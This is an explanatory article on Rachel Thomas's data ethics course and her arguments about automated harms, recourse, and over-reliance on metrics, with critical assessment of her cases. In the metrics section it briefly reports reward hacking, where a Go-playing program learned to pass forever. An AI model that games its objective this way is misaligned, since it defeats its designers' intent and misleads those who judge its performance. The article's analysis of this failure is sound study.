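# Rachel Thomas's AI ethics work and the Practical Data Ethics course

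## Who is Rachel Thomas, and what does her data ethics course teach?

Rachel Thomas is an American mathematician and data scientist who writes and teaches about how automated systems harm people. She co-founded fast.ai, which offers free courses in deep learning (the branch of machine learning behind image recognition and chatbots). She was also the first director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics, which the University of San Francisco (USF) opened in 2019. Her data ethics course, free online since August 2020, covers what she thinks people working in technology should know.

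Thomas finished a PhD in mathematics at Duke University in 2010 and became a quantitative analyst in energy trading. In *I was an AI researcher. Now, I am an immunology student* (2023), she recounts becoming so absorbed in machine learning in 2012 that she abruptly moved across the country to San Francisco. She worked as a data scientist and software engineer, including at Uber, and in 2016 founded fast.ai with Jeremy Howard, a former president of the data science competition site Kaggle. They wanted people outside a few rich companies and universities to be able to build machine learning systems. When she launched the USF center in August 2019, she addressed the objection that spreading a dangerous technology more widely is itself dangerous. She replied in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics* (2019) that the danger lies in leaving its design to a homogeneous and exclusive group.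 In January 2023 she began a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. She has since returned to AI, announcing in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026) that she had joined Answer.AI, the company that fast.ai had grown into.

A machine learning model is a program built from examples rather than written rule by rule. Developers gather the examples and choose what to predict and how to score errors. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the examples well. A hospital might train one on old patient records to estimate who is likely to have a stroke. People decide which records to include, what counts as a stroke and what happens to patients with high scores, and any of those decisions can hurt someone.

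Data ethics is the study of how collecting data and building systems on it can wrong or harm people, and what to do about it. Thomas works on present harms, those caused by systems already in use, such as cutting off a disabled person's care by mistake. People who worry about existential risk ask whether AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Present harms already have victims, and court records sometimes document them, while the case for existential risk rests much more on forecasts about future systems. When a listener asked Thomas in 2020 whether AI ethics was a "first world problem" next to war and poverty, she answered that her own question was "how are people being harmed now?"

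### The six lessons

Thomas first taught the course in January and February 2020, as an evening class for working professionals at USF's Data Institute. That spring she taught a version to USF's master's students in data science, who have to take a data ethics course. In April she also condensed much of the material into a two-hour lecture for fast.ai's deep learning course, and the transcript, *Ethics for Data Science*, shows how she tells many of the cases. She released the lessons free on 19 August 2020. Thomas (2020) used the name "Applied Data Ethics" in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course, is essential for all working in tech*, but the name on the course site is "Practical Data Ethics".

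The course starts with disinformation, which Thomas traces in the *Syllabus* to a mixture of design choices, bad actors, human psychology and misaligned financial incentives. Her main example is a 2016 protest in Houston. A Facebook group called Heart of Texas told people to come armed to an Islamic center, and another group called a counter-protest. Around 10 protesters and 50 counter-protesters turned up, but a Houston Chronicle reporter could not find any organizers. Many months later it came out that Russian operatives had set up both sides. Because the people who turned up were real Americans with sincere opinions, Thomas thinks it is a mistake to judge single posts as true or false. She wants students to look for the coordinated campaign, which usually contains some truth.

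The Russian operatives are the bad actors in that story, and the psychology is people's tendency to form opinions with their own group and against a rival one. For design and money, Thomas assigns an article by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. He argues that a recommendation system built to maximize watch time will favor videos claiming that other media lie, because viewers who believe this stay on YouTube longer. Not everyone accepts that recommendations matter so much, and in her notes to *Lesson 1* Thomas directs students to a counter-view by Rebecca Lewis.

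Thomas also warned about future misuse of language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The data journalist Jeff Kao found that fewer than 4% were truly unique, and that one campaign had assembled comments from interchangeable phrases to make them look individual. Over 99% of the unique comments supported keeping the rule. Thomas told the class that a campaign using a good language model would be virtually impossible to catch. Her concern still holds, since her example was GPT-2, which is weak by 2026 standards.

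The second lesson is on bias and fairness. Thomas finds the word "bias" too general to be useful, because different sources of bias call for different remedies. She devotes a video in *11 Short Videos About AI Ethics* to this point (Thomas, 2021). She relies on a framework of six types of bias by Harini Suresh and John Guttag of MIT. *Data Ethics*, the chapter she co-wrote for fast.ai's deep learning textbook, includes four of them.

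Representation bias arises when the training data leave some people out, so a better dataset helps. Researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces and found that IBM's had an error rate of 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.3% on lighter-skinned men. Only 4% of the images in one widely used set of face photographs showed dark-skinned women.

Gathering more data does not help with historical bias, where the data accurately record an unjust world. Thomas's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Reporters at ProPublica found that its false positive rate, the share of people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. More records from the same courts would reflect the same history. Thomas recommends talking to people who know the system from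 the inside, and cites a tutorial that a statistician ran with a former public defender and an innocent man who had been unable to afford bail. She also uses COMPAS to introduce the dispute over what fairness means. A score can imply the same chance of reoffending in both groups and still have a higher false positive rate for one of them, so whether it is fair depends on which definition is used.

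Measurement bias is the subtlest of the four. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer searched health records for the best predictors of stroke. A previous stroke came first and cardiovascular disease second, as expected, followed by accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. The records show who had symptoms, went to a doctor, got tested and received the diagnosis, rather than who had a stroke, and people who see a doctor about their sinuses will also see one about a stroke. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that differ. Doctors diagnose and monitor diabetes by the level of HbA1c in the blood, but those levels vary in complicated ways with ethnicity and sex, so a model that ignores this will misjudge some patients. The chapter leaves out two types, evaluation and deployment bias, according to the list in Critical Race Digital Studies' *What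 is a Machine Learning Algorithm?*.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. In the lecture, the face study is an example of representation bias, but the textbook lists it under historical bias. The difference matters a little because the label is supposed to indicate the remedy. The companies greatly improved their results on darker faces within about a year of the bad publicity, which suggests that the lecture's label is the right one.

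Students often object that humans are biased too. Thomas agrees, but replies that a model can make bias worse. For example, in one study of occupations, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the training data but only 11.6% of those the model correctly identified as surgeons.

Thomas doesn't cover ethical theory until lesson 3, where she presents it as a set of lenses from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. A team uses the rights lens to ask which option best respects the rights of everyone with a stake, and the justice lens to ask which option treats people equally or proportionately. The utilitarian lens is about which option does the most good and the least harm. The common good lens is about serving the whole community and not just some members, and the virtue lens is about the sort of person one wants to be.

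The lenses can raise different concerns about the same technology. Thomas mentions that the New York police put photographs of children as young as eleven into a face recognition database, although developers build such systems for adults and error rates are higher for children. A utilitarian might weigh crimes solved against false matches. Someone concerned with justice would ask who bears the errors, and someone concerned with rights might object to the database even if it made no errors. To show why fairness checks are not enough, Thomas cites a satirical paper by Os Keyes and colleagues in which a scheme for turning old people into nutrient slurry becomes fair, accountable and transparent. She admits that the lenses are Western, and holds that what counts is the ethical outlook of the people a technology affects.

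The practical half of the lesson is the Markkula Center's toolkit for engineers. Thomas picks out four of its tools:

- Ethical risk sweeping means looking for ethical problems on a regular schedule, much as security teams try to break into their own systems, and rewarding staff who find one.
- Expanding the ethical circle means consulting the people whose interests the team has so far merely assumed. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab did this for a strategy document on self-driving vehicles, with panels of young people, people who do not drive and people on extremely low incomes.
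- Thinking about the terrible people means asking who would want to abuse or weaponize the product, and what the design offers them.
- Closing the loop means setting up channels for feedback after launch, with named people responsible for acting on it.

Lesson 4, on privacy and surveillance, covers how companies and governments collect, sell and use personal data, and how surveillance helps suppress dissent and harms marginalized people most. The lead reading is a New York Times investigation of phone apps that track their users' locations, and an optional reading treats privacy as a collective problem. Two months after she first taught the subject, Thomas was rethinking it because governments wanted to use phones to trace COVID-19 infections. She thought any such power needed a clear purpose and an expiry date, and cited the American laws passed after 9/11 that had eroded privacy and remained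 in place.

In Lesson 5, Thomas turns from individual scandals to the industry that keeps producing them. She covers the over-emphasis on metrics (an argument she later made in a paper with David Uminsky, director of the Data Institute), platform design, and venture capital's preference for very fast growth. Her example is "blitzscaling", the strategy of growing as fast as possible in the belief that profits will follow. She argues that a company growing this fast has to automate and rely on metrics, has no time to think, and makes mistakes on a huge scale. This is plausible, though in the lecture she offers no comparison with companies that grew slowly.

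The last lesson is on algorithmic colonialism. Thomas uses the term for corporations from one country deploying technology in many others and extracting data and profits, often with little awareness of local culture. The main reading is Abeba Birhane's *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. A case from the lecture fits the description well, although Thomas uses it there to argue for regulation. People warned Facebook's executives in 2013, 2014 and 2015 that users in Myanmar were spreading hatred and inciting violence on the platform. Thomas believes that in 2015 the company had four contractors who spoke Burmese. A UN investigator later found that Facebook had played a determining role in the genocide of the Rohingya, the country's Muslim minority. When Germany passed a law against hate speech with fines of up to 50 million euros, Facebook hired 1,200 people there in under a year.

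### Cases before theory

Fast.ai's courses start with something that works and bring in theory once students have a reason to want it. The ethics course deliberately follows this order, but starts with things that have failed. Thomas says that beginning with disinformation and bias gives "context and motivation" for the foundations in lesson 3. Howard, who studied ethics at university, said more bluntly during the lecture that the philosophy had not helped him much in learning about ethics. But when a teacher picks cases because they went badly, students can't learn from them how often such systems go badly, or what a good one looks like. The textbook chapter includes at least one success, in which engineers at Meetup left gender out of part of their recommendation system so that it would not steer women away from technology events.

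Thomas compares her choices for the course with *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), an analysis by Fiesler, Garrett and Beard that grew out of a spreadsheet where teachers listed their own courses. The researchers surveyed 202 courses for their departments, topics and aims, according to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), and read 115 syllabi in depth. They sorted the content into 15 categories and found great variation, which they thought was "not a bad thing". They found more agreement on outcomes, with teachers most often wanting students to be able to critique technology, spot issues and make arguments.

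Thomas's learning goals are close to the norm. She wants students to identify types of bias and analyze new products for risks, and she adds practices they can use at work. She limits the content to topics she considers urgent, practical and currently harming people. The course has no lesson on environmental impact, labor, robots or cybersecurity, and it spends half a lesson on philosophy. Teachers disagree about whether ethics should be a separate course or part of every technical one. Thomas has done some of each, with a compulsory course at USF and a lecture in the middle of fast.ai's deep learning course.

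### Uptake, and whether such courses work

Thomas's material is also used outside the course. The textbook chapter largely follows a subset of her syllabus, and fast.ai kept the April 2020 lecture in a later edition of its deep learning course as *Bonus: Data ethics*. USC Libraries recommend the course in an online guide, and Emory University's library lists Thomas's *Practical Data Ethics*. Students in another data ethics course, *People vs. Algorithms*, read one of her pieces in their first full week. There seem to be no public enrollment or viewing figures.

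No one appears to have evaluated the course either, so whether it changes what its students do at work is unknown. Three studies of similar teaching help only a little, because they rely on what people report about themselves and don't follow anyone into a job. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed the ethics of technology designs together with AI agents. Their scores for noticing ethical issues and reasoning about consequences rose by more than one standard deviation between surveys before and after the session, a large effect. Participants in *We Are AI* (2025), a course for the general public, rated their understanding of responsible AI at 4.08 out of 10 beforehand and 6.33 afterwards, but only 12 people in that group filled in both surveys. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026), a study of a school course, states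 explicitly that its end-of-course surveys do not directly measure learning or changed behavior. In *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, Brown, Xie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on university courses and found a more basic gap, which is that most never defined "ethics".

There is also reason to doubt that lack of awareness is the main obstacle. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study based on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States, found that even people whose job is to raise these issues had limited room to change products. They could make some progress by appealing to legal compliance or product quality, but those arguments did not cover many of their other concerns. Thomas's students encountered the same difficulty in class. The *Week 6* forum thread includes links to research on bias training for police and hospital staff, and the argument that training is close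 to useless where the rest of the organization rewards the old behavior.

Thomas would probably not dispute much of this. During the lecture, a study group brought up the Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's rigged emissions tests, and asked what one employee can do when managers drive the wrongdoing. She said she would rather have seen higher-ranking people in jail. She advised looking into an employer's ethics before joining, organizing with colleagues, and leaving if one can afford to, which many people in Silicon Valley can. To address misaligned incentives, she wants regulation with penalties too large to write off as a cost of doing business, and she looks to engineers' own judgment in cases the law does not yet cover.

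## How, in her account, do automated systems harm people?

Thomas thinks automated systems do much of their harm by moving power from the people they affect to the institutions that run them. She made the argument in a talk in late 2021 and published the transcript in May 2023. In *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, Thomas (2023) accepts that systems should explain their outputs and work equally well for different groups, but argues that a system can do both and still hurt people.

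People denied a loan may ask why, but they usually want to know what to change to get one later. Thomas therefore asks for actionable recourse, a person's ability to learn what would change a decision about them and to get it changed. She takes the term from the computer scientist Berk Ustun, whose technical work covers the narrower problem of whether someone can get a better result from a fixed model by changing things within their control, such as their debts. Thomas also wants people to be able to correct a decision when the system itself is wrong. In France, an algorithm for food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed that she deserved the money but had no power to restore it.

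Contestability means designing a system from the start so that people can question and overturn its results. More often, developers assume the system will work and add a complaints process after it fails. Thomas thinks they leave out error checking partly because it costs money, which automation is often supposed to save, and partly because people believe computers don't make mistakes. She wants appeals to be "meaningful" and "timely", a standard she takes from a set of principles for moderating online content.

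### The Tammy Dobbs case

Thomas returns most often to the case of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the bathroom. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, paid for an aide to visit her at home. A nurse had allotted her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her she would get 32. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the only explanation was "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me".

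Arkansas had changed who decided how many hours of care a person received. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, nurses had used a questionnaire of more than 280 questions since 2013, but they set the hours themselves until 2016. After that, an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours. Only about 60 of the answers counted, and a score of three instead of four on some of them could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. The state chose how many hours went with each level of care. A nurse who saw what Dobbs needed could no longer give it to her, and a few officials settled thousands of cases at once. Thomas doesn't mention this transfer of authority, but it fits her argument about power better than the software bug she emphasizes.

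The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, which disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Those affected could see that something was wrong, but appealing rarely helped. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who took up their cases, said that only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage had won.

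The diabetes fault came to light at a federal trial in October 2016. De Liban asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to work out which group one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

Everyone involved could point to someone else. Nurses pointed to the computer. Fries thought whoever implemented the system should explain the results, and complained that Arkansas had ignored advice to phase in the changes. The vendor's president said the company had believed it was using the right version, though he accepted blame for the cerebral palsy fault. State officials discussed whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts, before one of them argued for compensation. Thomas is a little unfair to Fries, whom she describes as earning royalties through a private company.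 His organization, InterRAI, is a nonprofit network of researchers that licenses its tools to software companies for a small royalty.

Thomas says that a lengthy court case exposed the error and that patients got their care back. She is broadly right, but the legal victories were narrower than her account suggests. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on the state's failure to give proper notice, but against her claim that the system lacked ascertainable standards. In May 2018 a state court barred the algorithm because the public notice of the new rule had not described the change properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. Neither ruling rested on the coding errors. The agency issued a new rule that October and the court lifted its ban, according to the Arkansas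 Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

Fixing the software would not have been enough either. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, which seems to be more than the two known faults can explain. Dobbs got her hours back, lost them and got them back again, and still expected a cut at her next assessment. Some of the harm came from a formula working as the state intended. Better recourse can correct wrong calculations without settling how much care a state should pay for.

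### Robodebt and cheap operation at scale

Thomas argues that automation also lets an institution repeat a mistake cheaply, many thousands of times. Her example is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The software divided each yearly total by 26 and compared the result with the recipient's fortnightly reports.

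Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Staff used to check such discrepancies. A Senate committee explained in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* that under Robodebt, the government passed that work to the recipients. They had to find evidence of what they had earned years earlier.

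Thomas says the government went from issuing 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week. The committee's weekly figure is for letters asking people to check their income, and more than 36,000 of those letters led to no debt, according to the Goulburn Post's *Depth of auto debt debacle revealed*. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) gives a total of 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. That is roughly 4,000 a week over about four years, so Thomas probably overstates the increase, though the rate would still be around ten times the old one.

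In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", and found that removing human intervention was a key factor in the harm, according to ACS's *Crude and cruel*. The debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the commission was confident there had been other such deaths. In its *Report* (2023), the commission recommended remedies close to Thomas's: a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, publication of the algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government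 more than A$2.4 billion.

Thomas uses Robodebt and the Arkansas algorithm to show how machine learning affects power, but neither system used machine learning. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and the Arkansas algorithm worked like a flowchart. Her argument probably applies to machine learning too, since a learned model is also cheap to run and is usually harder to understand. But these cases are evidence about automation in general, and perhaps as much about politics. Carney cites work by Paul Henman, who denies that Robodebt was a "techno-failure" and blames a public service too eager to please ministers.

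Carney also thinks Australia has restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge automated decisions but has neglected harm to whole groups. A person who wins an appeal gets their own money back, but the formula keeps producing the same error for everyone else.

### Feedback loops, and systems that work

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have made more arrests in one of them. Software trained on arrests recommends sending more officers there. The added officers see more offenses and make more arrests, and the new records make the recommendation look correct. Thomas thinks recommendation systems do something similar when they offer conspiracy videos to people who have watched one. She explains how the policing loop would work but gives no measurements from a city where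 it happened, so this part of her case is weaker than the part on benefits.

In Thomas's account, accurate systems can also harm people. After Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial face analysis, some people concluded that developers just needed more photographs of dark-skinned women. Thomas agrees that developers should fix the data, but she also looks at how police use the technology. Officers in several American cities used face recognition to identify Black people who were protesting against police racism. Police can arrest an innocent person after a false match, but better accuracy makes another problem worse, because people may be afraid to protest if police can identify them.

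She concludes that this use is unethical whether or not the software works. She doesn't separate identifying everyone at a peaceful march from identifying one person suspected of violence there, and many people would judge those differently. Her broader point, that equal error rates can't show whether anyone should do the task or who should control the data, holds either way. Thomas recommends asking, as the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri does, how a system shifts power instead of whether it is fair.

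### Who can make a company act?

Thomas points out that the people a system harms often understand the problem first, as Facebook's critics in Myanmar did before the genocide there. The company ignored their warnings but quickly hired staff when Germany threatened it with fines, and Thomas concludes that companies respond to penalties.

The comparison supports her argument about incentives, but the countries differed in more than their laws. Germany is a rich market where Facebook could easily find staff who spoke the language. Fines also work only if the government is willing to use them well, and in Myanmar the army itself carried out the killings.

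Thomas and Bartolo (2022) discuss harms with no single victim in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, an essay from the year before Thomas published the talk. They define the problem through cases where adding up the injuries to individuals leaves out part of the harm. In one case, Bill Baine went months without unemployment benefits because identity-checking software failed to recognize his face. The app offered a video appointment, but the displayed wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes did not change for weeks. Baine lost income, but the wider public also loses time to systems like this and may stop trusting public services.

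Surveillance is their main example. Privacy law usually asks whether each person agreed to share their data. But if a city records everyone's movements, people may censor themselves or stay away from protests. Consent can't solve this, because a person who opts out still lives in a watched city. Removing names doesn't always help either, because combined data from exercise apps can still show where soldiers train.

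Thomas and Bartolo compare such harms to pollution, following the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. A factory may release a little waste each week. No single release does much damage, and a resident with asthma can't prove what caused it, but the total matters. European environmental law therefore lets people challenge harm to society without tying it to one person's injury. The comparison is a good argument for giving people similar legal routes against AI systems. It helps less in proving that harm has occurred, because chemicals in the air are much easier to measure than protests that never took place.

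Thomas and Bartolo think it is fair to worry that a government that treats disinformation as a harm to society can use the label to silence its opponents. But they don't think leaving the decision to mostly American companies is a solution, since the public can't hold those companies accountable. They hope citizens will claim the language of societal harm for democratic ends, though that hope offers little protection against a government that controls the courts. The essay also criticizes individual solutions and then closes with questions for readers to ask themselves before they log on to social media.

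### Are human decisions any better?

In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, "Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms," Alex Miller argued that critics should compare an algorithm with the human decisions it would replace, because people are biased too. Thomas (2018) agreed that people are biased, but replied that institutions use algorithms and human decision-makers differently. They apply algorithms to far more cases, often without a way to appeal, and staff may not feel able to overrule them.

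One of her examples, from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, is a student with bipolar disorder who wanted a summer job bagging groceries. Every store he tried used the same psychological test and rejected him. If ten managers each had an 80% chance of rejecting him and decided independently, the chance of ten rejections would be about 11%. If all ten relied on one test that had an 80% chance of rejecting him, it would be 80%. The average bias is the same in both cases, so studies that compare one human decision with one algorithmic decision would not detect the much greater risk that a shared test will shut him out completely.

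Logg (2019) makes a good counterargument in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, which is that companies go wrong when they blame the algorithm and return to human judgment, because the biased output could have shown them where their own past decisions were biased. Finding the bias may be easier than removing it, though. The Berkman Klein Center's *Machines don't necessarily fix our biases, they mirror them* (2019) examined common methods for making algorithms less biased and found that many of the most widespread do little about inequality.

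The same dispute arose in Arkansas. State officials said the old system had been open to favoritism, while people on the program replied that no one had produced evidence of it. When the court banned the algorithm, a federal official refused to let nurses set the hours again. The official called professional discretion a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. But the state had not projected the size of the algorithm's cuts, according to De Liban in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Apparently no one had measured whether the new method was better than the old one.

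The Arkansas case also shows that algorithms can be easier to check than human judgment. Fries could work out Jacobs's group again from her recorded answers, whereas no one can rerun a nurse's judgment from years ago. But it took a federal lawsuit to make that check happen. Missouri did better in 2018 by publishing a draft of its new home care algorithm, which let outside groups audit it before it took effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care*. The objection is right that algorithms make such checks possible, but Thomas is also right that institutions often don't allow them. She isn't asking for a return to unaided human judgment. At fast.ai she worked on what she calls augmented machine learning, in which designers divide the work between people and computers according to what each does well.

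### The same ideas in medicine

In *AI & medicine*, Thomas (2025) applies her account to the field she moved into. She is optimistic about using AI to discover drugs, read medical images and predict protein shapes. She also repeats concerns from her earlier talk, including scale, lack of recourse and feedback loops. She cites reporting that private insurers in Medicare, the American program for older people, have used algorithms to cut off care that patients need.

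Her newer argument is about patients whom doctors don't believe. The neurologist Ilene Ruhoy had a brain tumor that reached seven centimeters after doctors spent months attributing her symptoms to stress and overwork. Almost one in three patients with brain tumors see a doctor at least five times before they get an accurate diagnosis. Software that reads scans perfectly won't help someone whose doctor never orders a scan. Its training data may also include records that list patients with missed diagnoses as healthy or anxious.

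This is plausible, and it resembles the problem with stroke records that Thomas teaches in her course. But she gives no example in the talk of a diagnostic model that learned to dismiss patients in this way, so for now it is a warning about what could happen. Thomas wants patients to help design medical systems and to lead research. She points to a survey of 4,000 patients about more than 150 treatments, led by a pharmacologist who has long COVID. Surveys like this can capture experiences that medical records leave out, although respondents may not be typical of everyone who is ill.

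## What does the metrics paper argue, and does its evidence hold?

Thomas thinks many of the harms she teaches about happen because institutions pick a metric and optimize it as far as they can. A metric here is any number that people use to judge or steer a system, such as watch time or a test score. She first made this argument in a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), and covers it in lesson 5 of her course. Five weeks after the post, she told a Stanford workshop that metrics tend to favor what is easy to measure over genuine impact, according to Mishra, Clark and Perrault's *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

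She then expanded the post into a paper with David Uminsky, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). They released it as a preprint in February 2020, and the journal Patterns published it in May 2022. Most of the cases were already in the post. The preprint added some mathematics, the history of Goodhart's law, and studies of English hospitals and of shopping websites, and it turned the post's closing advice into three remedies. It is also more careful about a chart of YouTube recommendations. In the post, Thomas wrote that the chart "strongly suggests" that Russia Today, a state broadcaster, had gamed the algorithm. The preprint attributes that interpretation to Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer who collected the data, and mentions that the video got only about 55,000 views.

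### Why training a model turns a measure into a target

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers represented together by θ. The cost function, J(θ), combines the network's errors on all the training examples into a single number, often with a penalty for overly complicated models. The training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to θ, each calculated to lower J(θ), so developers have to express whatever they want from the model through that one number.

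Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, and the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI increases the risks of chasing metrics because in deep learning a measure is the target by definition.

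As a made-up example, suppose a platform has four videos. It has the average watch time for each one, and it has asked viewers how satisfied they were.

| Video | Average watch time | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled repair guide | 2 minutes | 3 |
| Clear recipe | 6 minutes | 6 |
| Good documentary | 12 minutes | 9 |
| Conspiracy film | 25 minutes | 4 |

A system that ranks by watch time will put the conspiracy film first, even though viewers are most satisfied with the documentary. Watch time looks like a sensible stand-in for satisfaction across the first three videos, because the two rise together. The ranking doesn't result from cheating, since the software has followed its developers' instructions exactly.

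The definition alone doesn't prove as much as Thomas and Uminsky suggest. A program that tells cats from dogs also minimizes a cost function, and doing so makes it better at the task. A target does harm when it differs from the goal and the optimization exploits the difference. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommendation systems and European law, attributes Goodhart's law to people changing their behavior in response to a measure, which doesn't happen in the cat and dog example. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* is closer to Thomas's view, because it treats AI optimization and human competition for a score as analogous problems.

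The argument also leaves out a standard safeguard, which is to test a model on examples it has never seen. *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, the textbook that supplies the J(θ) definition, explains that developers lower J(θ) on training data in the hope that the model will do well on such examples. The test catches a model that has only memorized its training data, but it wouldn't catch the conspiracy film, since new viewers would watch it for a long time too.

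Thomas and Uminsky also quote the mathematical definition of a metric as a distance between two elements of a set. The distance is never negative, is zero only when the two elements are the same, is equal in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third element. They admit that this isn't identical to the business meaning, but call the two "very much linked" and consider the definition relevant to cost functions.

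Most cost functions don't satisfy the mathematical definition of a metric. Squared error, one of the most common, breaks the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Going from 0 to 2 directly gives 2² = 4, while stopping at 1 gives only 1² + 1² = 2. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers and language models, generally changes when its two inputs are swapped. Watch time isn't a distance between two things. The argument doesn't depend on the definition, though. It requires only a number that ranks some outcomes above others and a process that pushes the number in one direction.

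### Four ways a measure can fail

Thomas and Uminsky use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four kinds of Goodhart failure. All four can happen on the hypothetical video platform.

Regressional failure comes from the gap between a goal and its proxy, the measurable thing that stands in for the goal. Some videos have long watch times because viewers fell asleep, and a system that picks only the highest scorers will pick too many of these. In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes, as with the conspiracy film. Causal failure happens when raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. If the platform starts playing the next video automatically, watch time may go up without anyone being happier. In adversarial failure, someone exploits the proxy for their own purposes, for example by paying for fake views.

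In reward hacking, a related problem, an algorithm scores well in a way that defeats its designer's intent. In one reimplementation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the computer player learned to pass forever if the rules allowed passing. Thomas and Uminsky treat such cases as part of their subject. But the term usually refers to an algorithm's internal behavior, and they mainly study systems where people and algorithms act together.

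### The four principles and their cases

The metrics paper's first principle is that any metric is a proxy for what people care about. Its main example is the stroke study from Thomas's course, where the records mostly showed who used health care. The study is a good example of a bad proxy, but not of Goodhart's law, because the records were misleading from the start and no one had made stroke diagnoses a target.

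The second principle is that people will game metrics, raising the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. This has the best evidence in the paper. In the 2000s, English hospitals were under heavy pressure to meet a four-hour limit on emergency department waits. Some canceled scheduled operations to free up staff, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Hospitals reported seeing 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Patients may misremember, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

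The target still did some good despite the gaming. The economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated in 2018 that the target reduced waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. They also found that it distorted doctors' decisions and led to more hospital admissions, but reduced deaths by about 14%. A collection of failures can show that people game targets, but finding out whether a target does more harm than good requires a study like this one.

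Teacher evaluation is another mixed case. Thomas and Uminsky cite cheating scandals in at least six American states, where teachers and principals altered students' test scores. Honest teachers can then lose their jobs, because students who arrive with inflated scores appear to get worse in their classes. The paper mentions that the Washington, DC, school district fired a teacher whom evaluators had described as creative and motivating.

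Dee and Wyckoff studied that district's evaluation system in 2015 by comparing teachers just above and just below its cutoffs. The threat of dismissal led more low-rated teachers to leave, and those who stayed improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of that improvement could be gaming, since the researchers measured it with the system's own ratings. In 2017, Adnot and colleagues found that students' test scores rose when low-rated teachers left and others replaced them. The district may be unusual, though, since Bleiberg and colleagues later examined similar reforms across the United States and found no average effect on student achievement.

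Essay grading is a clearer failure. When Thomas and Uminsky wrote, at least 22 states used software that focused on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated nonsense essays full of sophisticated words scored well. One program also gave essays from students in mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorized passages. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which makes that program, developed a filter for computer-generated nonsense, but the software still can't measure creativity.

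The third principle is that metrics overemphasize the short term. Wells Fargo, an American bank, treated cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a measure of long-term relationships. Under intense pressure to raise the number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. This case fits the principle about gaming at least as well. Like the cases of the English hospitals and the altered test scores, it did not involve AI. These cases are good evidence that organizations misuse metrics, but they don't show that AI makes the problem worse.

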